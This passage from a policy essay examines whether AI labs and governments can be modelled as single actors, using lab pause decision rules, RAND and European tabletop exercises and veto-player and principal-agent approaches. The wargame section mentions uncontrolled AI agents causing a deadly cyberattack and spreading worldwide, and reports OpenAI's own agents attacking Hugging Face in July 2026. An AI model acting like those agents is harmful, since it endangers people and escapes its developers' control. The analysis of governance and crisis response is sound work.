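where ρ is the correlation between the two decisions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. A correlation of a little over 0.5 is enough to make stopping worthwhile for the rival. If the executives tend to disagree, ρ is negative, and the probability can fall as low as 40%.

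Whether the run continues or stops when the two executives disagree matters at least as much as how correlated their decisions are. If the lab needed both approvals to *continue*, either executive could stop the run by refusing, and if they decided independently, the lab would stop in 91% of cases (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). Anthropic's policy seems closer to this, since its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether development can go ahead. Two labs with the same number of approvers and the same stated policy could therefore behave very differently.

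An outsider who had seen many of these decisions could predict the next one just as well without knowing how the lab makes them. If the lab had stopped about half the time, the outsider could treat it as a single actor that stops half the time. This forecast would fail when somebody left. If the lab replaced one executive with someone who approved only 30% of stops, the probability of a stop would fall from 49% to 21%. An analyst who knew the lab's decision rule and the new executive's views could change the forecast on the day of the appointment, but an outsider relying on the lab's record would need several more cases to notice the change. Nobody has a long record to rely on yet, and OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 are far too few to estimate a rate.

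### What games with human players show

Researchers also study these decisions by asking people to play the parts. Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to advanced AI, typically has four teams representing governments and technology companies. Its developers drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports their finding that companies in the games often stressed safety to governments but gave it a low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force against the team in the lead.

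The developers also saw American companies and officials in the game clash over autonomous weapons and then reach an agreement. In 2026 OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, but Anthropic's dispute ended up in two courts, so the game matched the subject of the real dispute better than its outcome. Each team plays a whole company or government, so much of the single-actor assumption is built into the game, although the players on a team can argue among themselves.

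RAND, an American research organisation, uses a format with more room for internal disagreement. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that began in the spring of 2025. In each, 11 to 14 people played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. They had to respond to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, without knowing who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

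The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they thought the attack was an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so they wanted the government to get better at identifying attackers quickly. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over.

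The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports this finding. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, and OpenAI found out partly by luck. But employees at two companies identified the attacker, whereas the exercise focused on the cabinet.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game that was run six times. Players first heard that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The race models are divided by the same disagreements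 about values, but here the disagreements arose among people advising one president.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions held in Germany, the Netherlands and France in 2026. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had funded, to carry out cyberattacks. The government could not reliably test the model and depended on what its developer chose to share. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. In the second half, a competitor with few safeguards released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost the leverage it had had over a single developer.

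RAND had run 52 exercises with nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 hours of play, by the time Girven wrote about the programme. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) used the format to explore biological dangers and suggested measures including better disease surveillance and counterintelligence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a similar exercise in which participants had little time and ambiguous intelligence.

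These games are weak evidence about what officials would do. Of the 50 places at RAND's four Robot Insurgency tables, current or former senior officials filled 7 and other government staff filled 10. Researchers and analysts took the rest, and in one run 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND asked players to represent their assigned office's interests but did not require them to. Nobody could lose a job, a budget or an election over a bad answer. The organisers also adjusted the scenario between runs, which makes the runs harder to compare.

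RAND's designers had agenda control too, because they wrote the options that the fictional staff presented. The exercises also ended with advice to the president. In May 2026, Trump refused to sign an executive order that his officials had agreed on, so an exercise that stopped at their agreement would have predicted the wrong result.

Smith and colleagues use the games to find out what information and plans officials would want in a crisis. The games are better suited to that than to forecasting decisions, which Smith and colleagues do not claim to do. If several groups of experienced people all ask who carried out an attack, it is worth preparing to answer that question.

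### When one actor is close enough

A simple test of the single-actor assumption is whether the decision would probably have been the same with different people making it. The decision usually would have been the same if outside pressure left little choice. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, almost any chief executive who meant to obey would have switched the models off for everyone, as Anthropic did, because there was no quick way to identify the foreign users. An analyst can explain the shutdown without knowing what each person at the company argued for.

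The assumption is also reasonable if one person decides and has good information. Kennedy's secret offer to remove the American missiles from Turkey comes close to meeting both conditions. Mark Zuckerberg can overrule anyone at Meta, but that authority alone is not enough, because he depends on staff to tell him what a model can do. Allison's critics were right that a determined leader can override a bureaucracy, but the leader must first know that there is a reason to.

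A third case is a question about long-run averages, such as whether stronger competition tends to shorten safety testing. A theorist studying this can ignore a party that a lab planned too early or a committee that met late. Such accidents lengthen some tests and shorten others, so they partly cancel out over many releases, unless they all affect testing in the same direction. For example, if launch teams everywhere earn bonuses for releases, their reports will be too optimistic on average, and a model that assumes well-informed leaders will keep underestimating the risk.

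Exact timing is much harder to predict with a single-actor model, as Trump's cancelled signing in May 2026 showed. Anyone who needs to know when a government will act should find out who still has to agree and who can reach the leader first.

A promise is credible only if the people who could break it have reasons to keep it. Managers at OpenAI could keep turning down the Superalignment team's requests for the computing power the company had promised it, and Anthropic's board could withdraw the company's promise to pause. In both cases, the company's general interest in safety was a poor guide to what it would do. Knowing who could change the promise, whom keeping it would inconvenience and whether outsiders would notice if it was broken would have been more useful.

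Signals in a crisis are easy to misread because different people may be sending them. Even a single sender can be hard to read when he has to satisfy his superiors and the other side at the same time. Read alone, Emil Michael's March 2026 memo about Anthropic suggested a long fight, while his email to the company's chief executive two days later suggested a settlement. Between nuclear powers, an observer who assumes that every message reflects one plan could infer a threat that doesn't exist to make the messages fit together.

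A change of personnel can also suddenly make a single-actor forecast out of date, as the example of the replaced executive shows. If an organisation's policy changes soon after an appointment while its circumstances stay the same, the analyst should suspect that the old policy reflected the views of particular people.

### Choosing another model

Analysts who reject the single-actor model have several alternatives, and all of them require more information.

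| Approach | What the analyst needs to know | What it is best for | How it can be stretched to fit any result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actor | Goals, options and beliefs | Incentives and broad trends | Choose goals that make the decision look sensible |
| Veto players | Who must agree, what each wants and what happens if nobody agrees | Whether a change can pass | Decide afterwards who had a veto |
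| Principal–agent | What subordinates know, what they gain and what the leader can check | Whether to trust reports and promises | Suppose that someone hid information |
| Simulated factions | Each faction's aims and power, and how factions make deals | The range of possible outcomes | Adjust each faction's power until the simulation matches |

Veto-player analysis is often the easiest place to start, since laws and safety frameworks name the formal players. They rarely name the informal ones, such as OpenAI's staff, who had no vote in November 2023, or David Sacks, who had no formal power over the May order.

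A principal–agent analysis needs evidence from inside the organisation, such as a comparison between what a testing team found and what it told executives. Outside evaluators with employee-level access may be able to supply this evidence. Without it, an analyst can point out that a team had a reason to mislead executives but can't show that it did.

In a simulation of factions, an analyst gives each faction its aims and a certain amount of influence, and a computer works out which coalitions form. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed a well-known model of this kind, which uses experts' estimates of what each participant wants, how much influence they have and how much they care. For five factions, the analyst needs 15 estimates and must also choose rules for how the factions bargain. Many combinations of those numbers would produce the same decision, so matching one past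 decision is weak evidence that the estimates are right. A simulation is more useful for finding out which estimates affect the result. If the result stays the same when a faction's influence doubles, the analyst doesn't need to refine that estimate.

An analyst could start by modeling the lab or government as a single actor, then add the people who must agree, and stop when more detail no longer changes the forecast. Writing the forecast down before the decision is also essential. For example, Jay Clayton's task force is due to report around 1 February 2027. An analyst who thinks factions will determine its recommendations should say beforehand which members have to agree, what each of them wants, and which recommendation would prove the forecast wrong.
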